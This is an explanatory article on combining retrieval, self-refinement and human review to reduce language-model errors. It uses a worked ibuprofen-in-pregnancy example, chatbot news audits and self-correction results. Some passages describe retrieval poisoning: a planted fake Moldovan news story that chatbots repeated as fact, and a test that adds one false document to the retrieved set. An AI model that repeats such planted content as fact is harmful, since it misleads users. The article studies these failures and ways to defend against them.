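# Combining retrieval, self-refinement and human feedback to make language models more reliable

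## What are these pipelines made of, and what are they meant to achieve?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. These models run chatbots, AI search tools and many of the systems that answer questions in medicine, law and customer service. They sometimes state falsehoods, so developers often place them in a pipeline. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps, some done by models and some by people, that turns a question into a checked answer.

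Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant text from a collection or the web and gives it to the model before the model answers. Self-refinement is a loop in which the model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. People contribute through feedback or review. Human feedback consists of ratings, comparisons or corrections that developers use to train or adjust the system. In human review, a person checks a particular answer before anyone relies on it. Combining these methods is meant to produce answers that are true, well supported and acceptable to the people they affect.

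### Why a fluent answer can be false

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which. Further training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or that the available sources do not support. They begin in pretraining, and mistakes in the text are only part of the cause. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proved that a model will tend to produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

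Their argument ties writing to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can serve as such a judge: count a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold, and as an error otherwise. The theorem is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_judge is the share of wrong verdicts on an even mix of valid statements and errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, no pattern separates the right date from the wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like these, the rate of hallucination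 after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

In an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

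Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't cure this because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The same team lists retrieval, self-checking and human feedback among the remedies that work. None of them removes the problem entirely, because some facts, such as a birthday nobody has published, can't be found by searching.

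### Where the parts came from

The parts began as largely separate lines of research. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG under that name. Its system used Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and another did the same for the question, so that related texts had similar vectors. The system then gave a language model the question and the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector. People compared 452 pairs of machine-written quiz clues and judged the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the version from a model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. Replacing the passage index with a newer one updated the system's knowledge with no new training. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT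 added human feedback to a model that searched the web. In 2023, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues) showed that a model could criticise and redraft its own text using prompts alone.

### One question, followed through

Suppose a woman who is 24 weeks pregnant asks a health assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain, and mentions that her doctor has put her on low-dose aspirin. Both drugs are NSAIDs, a family of common painkillers. The pipeline run below is invented but uses real documents.

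*The Survey of Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation in Large Language Models* (Huang and Huang, 2024) divides the basic RAG workflow into indexing, retrieval and generation. The developers have already done the indexing, so the system starts with retrieval. The top passage comes from BUMPS's *Pain relief*, a leaflet from a British information service on medicines in pregnancy. According to the passage, a doctor might prescribe ibuprofen in the first and second trimesters, and women should not use it after 30 weeks. Because the retriever returns passages rather than whole pages, it leaves out the notice about this advice that comes directly afterwards in the leaflet, under the words "PLEASE BE AWARE".

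The model drafts the answer "You can take ibuprofen until week 30." A new prompt then asks the same model to compare the draft with the passage and list specific faults. The model responds that the draft leaves out the passage's mention of a doctor and bases a safety limit on a single undated passage.

In this pipeline, the critique triggers another search. If the model rewrote the draft without new information, which would be unaided self-correction, it could put the doctor back but would know no more about the limit. *RAGSmith* (2025) calls this arrangement "agentic RAG", in which the model can use search as a tool, reword its query and collect more evidence before it answers. An early error can also mislead the later steps, so *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) recommends a separate checking model to stop the loop when this happens.

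The new query is for recent safety warnings from regulators, and it finds two. In October 2020, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2020), began recommending that women avoid NSAIDs from week 20 of pregnancy instead of week 30, because the drugs can cause rare but serious kidney problems in the unborn baby. The British regulator, the MHRA (2023), in *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)*, also tells women to avoid them from week 20 unless a professional advises otherwise, but rules them out after week 28, while the American cut-off is week 30. The search also returns the NHS's *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking or using ibuprofen*, which recommends paracetamol. That page was due for review in November 2024, so a date check would flag it, even though its advice on ibuprofen agrees with both regulators.

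The revised answer tells the woman that at 24 weeks she should avoid NSAIDs, including ibuprofen and aspirin, and that paracetamol is the usual choice. The passages support all of this, but a pharmacist who reviews the answer sees a problem with "aspirin". Later in its notice, the FDA exempts the low 81 mg dose that doctors direct some women to take for pregnancy-related conditions. If this woman's doctor had put her on it, the answer might have led her to stop. The pharmacist corrects the sentence and approves the rest.

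The last step is to store the correction for reuse. In *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2026) built a system at Intel that rewrites each user correction as a self-contained statement, stores it under the question that prompted it, and retrieves it when someone asks a similar question. On 30 questions about recent events, the system raised the average grade from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. This is thin evidence, because a model did the grading and the team used the feedback itself to create the test questions.

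Stored corrections also become outdated. A pharmacist's note from 2019 would have preserved the 30-week limit. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*, handle this by ranking older decisions lower. They multiply each record's similarity score by a factor below one for every record added since. In their tests, which used simulated customer-support tickets and people, the discount reduced errors where the rules had changed and increased them where the rules had stayed the same.

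### Changing the model or changing the answer

The pharmacist's review changed one answer, and the stored note will change similar answers later, but the model itself stays the same. Mazzoni and Failla point out the practical advantage of keeping each past decision as a separate record that someone can find and inspect, whereas a model that learns from decisions absorbs them into its internal numbers.

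Human feedback in training changes the model itself. Typically, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The adjustment and its side effects carry over to every later conversation, including those on subjects no rater saw. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, this training also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Raters who share a bias can pass it on to the whole system, whereas a reviewer who misses an error lets through one bad answer.

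### Two kinds of norm

Epistemic norms are standards for handling knowledge: making true claims, supporting them with evidence, using sources fairly and being honest about uncertainty. Societal norms are a community's standards of conduct, such as avoiding harm, being fair, obeying the law and respecting differing views.

An answer can meet one set of requirements and break the other. Suppose a manager asks a workplace assistant why an employee has stopped taking ibuprofen, and the assistant correctly replies that she is pregnant, citing her medical file. That is a gross breach of privacy. Conversely, a warm, tactful message could wrongly tell a worried woman at 32 weeks of pregnancy that ibuprofen is fine. The distinction matters for judging pipelines because a revision step can serve either purpose. Madaan and colleagues illustrate theirs with an email that changes from "Send me the data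 ASAP" to a polite request. This revision is meant to improve the email's tone and does not make it more accurate.

### How to score an answer

The obvious measure is correctness, or whether a claim is true. Checking it takes someone who knows the answer, or a trusted reference. A claim is supported if the cited source, read on its own, backs it up, which a reader can check without being an expert. A claim can easily meet one standard but not the other. For example, the leaflet supported the 30-week limit in the first draft, but that limit didn't match current advice.

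The usual measures of citation quality come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that their citations, taken together, fully support. Here, every statement about the outside world needs a source, however obvious it is. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. A citation that supports only part of its claim counts if the claim's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

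Here is a made-up answer to the ibuprofen question, with five claims that need sources and four citations.

| Claim | Citation | Support from the citation | Adequate sourcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US advice is to avoid ibuprofen from about week 20. | FDA | Full | Yes |
| The cut-off is week 30 in the US and week 28 in the UK. | FDA, MHRA | Half each, full together | Yes |
| Paracetamol is the best painkiller in pregnancy. | MHRA | None | No |
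| Ibuprofen can reduce the fluid around the baby. | None | – | No |
| A week's course is harmless. | None | – | No |

Two of the five claims have adequate sources, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. One citation gives full support and two give partial support that counts, so precision is (1 + 2)/4, or 75%. Liu and colleagues combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.40 / (0.75 + 0.40), or about 52%.

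Judged on correctness rather than citations, four of the five claims are true. The paracetamol claim matches the NHS advice but has the wrong citation, and the claim about fluid is in the FDA notice. Only the last is false, since low fluid has occasionally appeared within 48 hours of starting treatment. The citation scores are also easy to game. Deleting the last three claims would raise both recall and precision to 100%, but the answer would no longer tell the woman what she can take instead. Readers' impressions can't replace the scores either. In an audit of four search products in early 2023, Liu and colleagues found that the answers people thought more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

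Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence is insufficient, needs its own score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for an error in advance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, which beats abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should therefore always guess if there is no penalty, answer only when p is above 50% if the penalty is 1, and answer only when p is above 90% if the penalty is 9.

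Whether a method improves a model can depend on how answers are scored. The same team had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This cut right answers from 71% to 61%, but it also cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

Another way to test abstention is to ask about things that do not exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were given 200 invented species names and told they could answer "NA". The models still classified between 0.5% (GPT-5-nano) and 92% (a small Llama model) of the invented species. A program that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score on this test, so the results mean little without each model's score on real species.

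Studies also differ in what they count as a hallucination. One scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, covered 21 sources, only five of them empirical. Their definitions, models and outcome measures varied so much that the reviewers did not combine the numbers, and hallucination rates from different papers can seldom be compared directly.

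## How far does retrieval alone make answers reliable?

Retrieval helps most with facts that are newer than the model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC stories, in six languages, over two weeks in February 2026. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and the least accurate, the older GPT-4o mini, got 69.0%. The team also ran chatbots without search on the questions from the US and Canada. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among the five options would score 20%.

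The multiple-choice format inflates the products' accuracy. When the team removed the options from one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. Even so, search clearly supplied facts that the models lacked, although most of the remaining errors also began with search.

### From a question to a passage

Before anyone asks a question, developers split each document into passages, because a whole document usually covers too many subjects to match any one question closely. Long passages still mix subjects, but short ones lose their context, as when the system retrieved the leaflet's 30-week limit for ibuprofen without the notice that followed it.

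An embedding model then turns the passages, and later the question, into vectors. A common alternative to the inner product that Lewis and colleagues used is cosine similarity, which divides out the vectors' lengths so that only their directions count:

$$\cos(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. If q were (3, 4) and p were (4, 3), the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The score reflects how similar the question and passage are in subject and wording, not whether the passage is true. "You can take ibuprofen until week 30" and "You can take ibuprofen until week 20" would have very similar vectors, and the formula doesn't take into account which one matches current advice.

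Nearest-neighbour search picks the passages with the highest scores. Comparing a question with every passage is slow when there are many millions, so large systems often use an approximate index, which checks only the most likely regions and occasionally misses a good match. Search also can't find pages that are missing from the index. Web pages are missing partly for legal reasons, because publishers can tell AI companies not to send crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to their sites. The BBC does this, and in the February audit Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers. When these models answered correctly, they had usually found the facts on other sites.

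Many systems then rerank the results. A slower model processes the question together with each of the top passages and reorders them. It can detect that a passage is about a different drug from the one in the question, which a comparison of two separately computed vectors may miss. But it can only reorder the passages it receives, and it can rank the right one too low to be used.

Finally, the software places the remaining passages in the prompt alongside the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. Adding passages raises the chance of including the right one but also brings in distracting text. Models also tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input, which is one reason *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model short extracted facts instead of whole documents.

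Chatbots that search the live web rely on a search engine for much of this work. The model writes the query and chooses which results to read, and it can do either badly.

### Where the errors come from

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers in their audit by cause. In 38.8% of cases the search had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it had found a source on the same topic with different details. Misreading the correct source accounted for only 3.3%. The labels are rough, since all three models agreed in just 54.5% of cases, but the gap between search failures and misreadings is too large to be explained by labeling errors.

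Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two members of the team, describes a chatbot that failed to find the right source. A BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbot instead found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. It had read that site correctly, and 10% would be defensible as general knowledge, but it was the wrong answer to a question about the article. Average accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. Chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. All the queries came from servers in the US, which may have biased the results towards English.

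A search that works properly can also return false information. Euronews (2025) described a fake news report, made to look like it came from a Romanian outlet, in which an AI-generated voice imitating the leader of Moldova's parliament compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the story as fact, and several linked to sites in a Russian propaganda network. People can plant such a story without access to the model by publishing pages that its search will find.

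Models sometimes retrieve the right page but don't follow it. In 8.2% of the errors in the February audit, the model replaced the source's content with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. In a related kind of error, an answer gave 40 km where the source gave 35.76 km. Overriding the source accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, more than twice the share for any other model. Suzgun and colleagues think the same tendency supports Gemini's high overall accuracy, so training it away might not be a clear improvement.

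The remaining failure is a citation that doesn't support its claim, even when the claim is true. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test from early 2025 in which xAI's Grok often identified a news article correctly but linked to an address that didn't exist. Of 200 answers from Grok 3, 154 had citations that led to error pages.

More accurate answers don't necessarily have better citations. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi ran the 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google and checked the AI summaries above the results. The summaries were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers couldn't verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of all answers that were both right and verifiable fell from about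 54% to 40%. Oumi used a strict standard, failing any answer that the links didn't fully support, according to Search Engine Land. Google says the study has "serious holes".

Deep research systems search repeatedly and then write several pages with citations, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that these systems and ordinary commercial models invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. It also points out that the usual tests of citation support don't check whether an address exists, so they make the systems look more reliable than they are.

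*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced where citation errors arise in deep research systems that divide the work among several models. In one such system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the main agent, which coordinates the others. Most of those were faulty citations, and 31% were statements that no source supported. Poor search explained most errors on short news questions, but many of AI-Q's errors arose while the model was putting the report together, and better search would do little to prevent those.

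### Audits of products in use

The Grok results come from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the findings that March. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

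The tools also rarely reported that they had failed. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, mainly because they gave definite answers more often. Some publishers blocked some of the crawlers, so a tool couldn't always be expected to find the article, but it could have reported that it hadn't. Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges that the task may not resemble what people normally ask, and the researchers ran each query only once.

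*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published later that year, used more natural questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a problem in 31%, factual accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. DW, one of the broadcasters, reported that the assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, although more than half of the faulty answers had no significant factual error. Some of the errors were elementary. Soon after the election of Pope Leo, for example, Copilot named Francis as the pope and said in the same answer that Francis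 was dead.

Adding search also made chatbots less likely to decline a question. When a chatbot can always find something to cite, it has one less reason to decline. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims in circulation. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after they had adopted live search. The share of answers that repeated a falsehood nearly doubled, to 35%.

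The newest tests are more encouraging, though uneven. In August 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported on a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Two days earlier, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) had published a less encouraging analysis. Several models gave its staff misinformation about AI-generated images and false claims online, both before and after Full Fact had written about them. Publishing a correction online evidently doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it. Both tests concentrated on known falsehoods, so neither measures how often chatbots answer everyday questions wrongly.

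Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closer to ordinary use. For ten weeks its team asked leading chatbots the same questions every day and graded the answers to 22 of them by hand, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots repeatedly made subtler errors, presenting outdated policies as current or giving the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such answers can be based on a genuine official page.

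Even with good search, a chatbot can answer wrongly if the question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in some of their American and Canadian questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". For example, one altered question credited a figure of 53% to the Heritage Foundation, when the article had credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Spotting the mistake didn't always lead to the right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false details but answered correctly only 46% of the time. The test had only 100 questions per model, all in English and all designed to mislead. But people often misremember the news, and a test made only of questions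 without mistakes would have missed this problem.

One remedy is to search a trusted collection instead of the open web. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models relying on memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which averages performance across the possible verdicts and has a maximum of 1. Extra reasoning added only 0.06. Built-in web search wasn't enough either. Giving the models high-quality evidence that people had selected helped most.

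Law is a harder test because a real case may not support the argument it is cited for. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford examined research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search the companies' own legal databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but often enough that lawyers would still need to check the citations.

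### When the passages and the model disagree

A retrieved passage can contradict what the model learned in training, and either can be wrong. The passage was right about the pope but wrong about the Moldovan politician. Jiang and colleagues measured how much damage a bad passage can do. Each of their questions comes with 10 or 20 Wikipedia documents and requires facts from several of them. To each question's set, they added one document containing plausible misinformation written by a language model.

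Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered 1,000 questions from each of three sets. The table gives the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 18.9 | 16.1 | 2.7 |
| RAG, genuine documents only | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| RAG, one false document added | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Excluding documents that a model rates as unreliable | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
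| ReliableRAG, with a model's credibility ratings | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG, with ideal credibility ratings | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

A single false document removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval on two of the three sets, and on the third the model performed worse than it did with no documents.

ReliableRAG limits the damage by judging individual facts. A language model first breaks each document into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Another model then rates each triple's credibility from 0 to 10. It checks whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them holds. For instance, Albert Einstein and the Nobel Prize in Physics are both real, but a triple that makes Einstein its first recipient should score badly. The system combines this rating with the triple's relevance to the question:

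$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{credibility}$$

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The system keeps the triples with the highest R, and a model picks one to start a chain of reasoning. The question and the chain so far then form the next query, and the process repeats until the chain contains enough information to answer the question. Only facts from the finished chains go into the final prompt.

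With ideal ratings, ReliableRAG beat ordinary RAG on genuine documents, so the method organises the evidence as well as removing false information. In practice, a model has to supply the ratings, and the advantage over discarding suspect documents shrinks to 1.7 points on HotpotQA and between 4 and 7 points on the other datasets. The rater also relies on what it learned in training. If it learned that ibuprofen is acceptable until week 30 of pregnancy, it might give a low rating to the warning that changed the limit.

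Checking passages more carefully can't help when none of them contains the answer. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) train the model to recognise such cases. They first tested whether a model could answer each question from memory, and had GPT-4o judge whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. If the answer was available from either source, the training examples favoured giving it. Otherwise, they favoured "I don't know" even over the correct answer, which could only be a lucky guess.

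ERA also estimates how strongly memory and passages conflict. One added component processes the question with its passages, and another processes the question alone. Each divides a total of 1 among three verdicts: an answer has support (s), it lacks support (u), or the evidence is too weak to tell. The conflict score is

$$\kappa = s_{\text{memory}} \cdot u_{\text{passages}} + u_{\text{memory}} \cdot s_{\text{passages}}$$

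If the memory component assigns 0.8 to support and 0.1 to no support, and the passage component assigns 0.1 to support and 0.8 to no support, their disagreement κ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65. If the passage component instead assigns 0.1 to each and leaves 0.8 undecided, κ is only 0.09. Training gives extra weight to examples where κ is high and the passage component is confident, so an undecided component isn't treated as disagreeing.

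Shin and colleagues compared ERA with DTA, an earlier method that also trains models to abstain, on three sets of factual questions. On a combined measure of answering and abstaining, with a maximum of 1, ERA scored 0.545 to DTA's 0.465 with Qwen3-8B, and 0.604 to 0.524 with Llama 3.1 8B. Both models still made many mistakes with ERA. Only 53% of the answers Qwen attempted were right, and it abstained on just 41% of the questions whose answers were in neither its memory nor the retrieved passages. Llama did better, at 68% and 76%, but about half of its abstentions were on questions it had the information to answer.

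## Can a model correct itself without outside evidence?

A model can also improve an answer by checking its own draft without searching for anything, which takes fewer resources than retrieval. This works fairly well for faults the model can spot by rereading, such as a missing word or a curt tone. It has worked poorly on errors of fact and reasoning, at least when a prompt simply tells the model to check its work. Training has helped more than prompting, and models trained to reason at length now catch many of their mistakes before they answer.

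### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan and colleagues used the same model for every step, with three prompts. The model writes a draft from the first prompt. The second contains the task, the draft and a few examples of useful feedback, and the model responds with suggested changes. The model then uses the third prompt to write a new draft that follows the feedback. This prompt includes all the earlier drafts and comments so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. Feedback and redrafting alternate until the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in these tests.

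In one example, a model wrote a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model then criticized the program as slow, suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, and used it in the next draft. On some tasks, specific feedback like this made a large difference. When ChatGPT had to rewrite text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with vague feedback and 0 with none.

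In a 2023 study, GPT-4 improved on all seven tasks when it revised its own answers, but by very different amounts. In conversation, judges preferred its revised replies to its first ones 74.6% of the time. When it had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, its coverage rose from 15% to 45%. On maths problems, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's didn't change at all. The weak point was the feedback. For 94% of its maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although a quarter of those answers were wrong. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, its maths score rose by more than 5 points.

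### Why early results looked better than they were

Other early studies had reported large gains on reasoning from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found three flaws in such experiments. The most serious was that two of the studies checked each draft against the answer key and had the model revise only the wrong ones. The model could therefore never spoil a right answer, and every wrong answer got another try. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and guesses among five options will be right 20% of the time with one guess, but 60% of the time with up to three different guesses.

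Huang and colleagues ran the tests with and without the answer key. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models answered HotpotQA's questions without any documents. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when the key shows a right answer | After two rounds without the key |
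|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every case where it had risen. GPT-3.5 fell furthest on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant and a prompt to reconsider can push the model towards one of them. The wording of the prompt matters too. In one maths problem, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that 30 days of yogurt would cost $75. When it was then prompted to "find problems with your answer", it reported a mistake that wasn't there. A milder request to verify the answer cut GPT-4 Turbo's loss to half a point on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, but no wording improved accuracy.

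Another flaw was comparing revision with a single answer. Revision takes extra calls to the model, which could instead be used to generate more independent answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K using debate with nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%, so debate improved accuracy less than voting with the same number of responses.

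Finally, some studies gave the model a poor first prompt. In Self-Refine's concept-coverage task, the original instructions didn't clearly ask for all the concepts, but the feedback prompt did, and ChatGPT's score rose from 44% to 67% after revision. Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt and got 81.8% with no revision. Adding Self-Refine's revision step lowered that score to 75.1%. A developer whose revision step keeps fixing the same fault could try changing the original instructions first.

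In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction and concluded that feedback is the bottleneck. They found no study in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Revision did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training, or on tasks unusually well suited to it. For example, checking whether a paragraph includes 30 given concepts is much easier than writing it, whereas checking a chain of reasoning can be as hard as producing it. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that models can usually tell whether a reply is inappropriate, so revision may improve style or safety where it fails to improve reasoning.

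### What one round of revision does

Revision raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. Suppose a share p of the answers is right to begin with. Let b be the chance that revision breaks a right answer and c the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The new share of right answers is

$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)c$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong ones that become right. With p = 0.8, c = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the new share is 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82. If b is 0.10 instead, the new share is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, and the same skill at fixing errors now comes with a net loss. There are four right answers for every wrong one, so breaking 10% of the right ones cancels out fixing 40% of the wrong ones. In general, revision helps when

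$$c > \frac{p}{1-p}\,b$$

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the more accurate a model already is, the harder it is for revision to help. If a share p of its first answers are right, revision must fix wrong answers at more than p/(1 − p) times the rate at which it breaks right ones. This multiplier is 3 when 75% of answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a revision step that breaks more than one right answer in 19 does harm even if it fixes every wrong one. A step that helped an older model can therefore make its more accurate successor worse.

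Average scores don't show how often a model fixes wrong answers or how often it breaks right ones. In Huang and colleagues' test, one round of revision took GPT-4 from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so Reitich calculates that the model fixed between zero and nine answers and broke between 8 and 17. When the answer key was used to protect right answers from revision, the score rose from 191 to 195, so the model must have fixed exactly four. To learn both rates, developers have to record whether each answer was right before and after revision.

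The rates at which a model fixes and breaks answers also depend on the whole setup, including what the model sees when it revises. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. After seeing these solutions, which came from Mistral, Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 answers and broke 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. This was advice from another model rather than self-correction, but in both cases the net gain in right answers is the number fixed minus the number broken.

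### What happens after many rounds

If b and c stay the same, the formula applies again in each round. Writing p_t for the share of right answers after t rounds and rearranging gives

$$p_{t+1} = c + (1-b-c)\,p_t$$

Accuracy stops changing when p_{t+1} equals p_t. Calling that value p*, we get (b + c)p* = c, so

$$p^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − b − c. With c = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the limit is about 86%, and each round leaves 65% of the gap. Raising b to 0.10 lowers the limit to 75%. Unless b and c are both 0 or both 1, the starting accuracy doesn't affect the limit, so a model that starts at 95% with c = 0.3 and b = 0.05 will drift down towards 86%.

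In Huang and colleagues' test, Llama 2 scored 62.0% on GSM8K before self-correction, 43.5% after one round and 36.5% after two. If the rates were the same in both rounds, each round made about 42% of the correct answers wrong (b) and about 20% of the wrong answers correct (c). At those rates, accuracy would eventually fall to about 32%. But two rounds are just enough to calculate the rates and can't show whether they stay constant.

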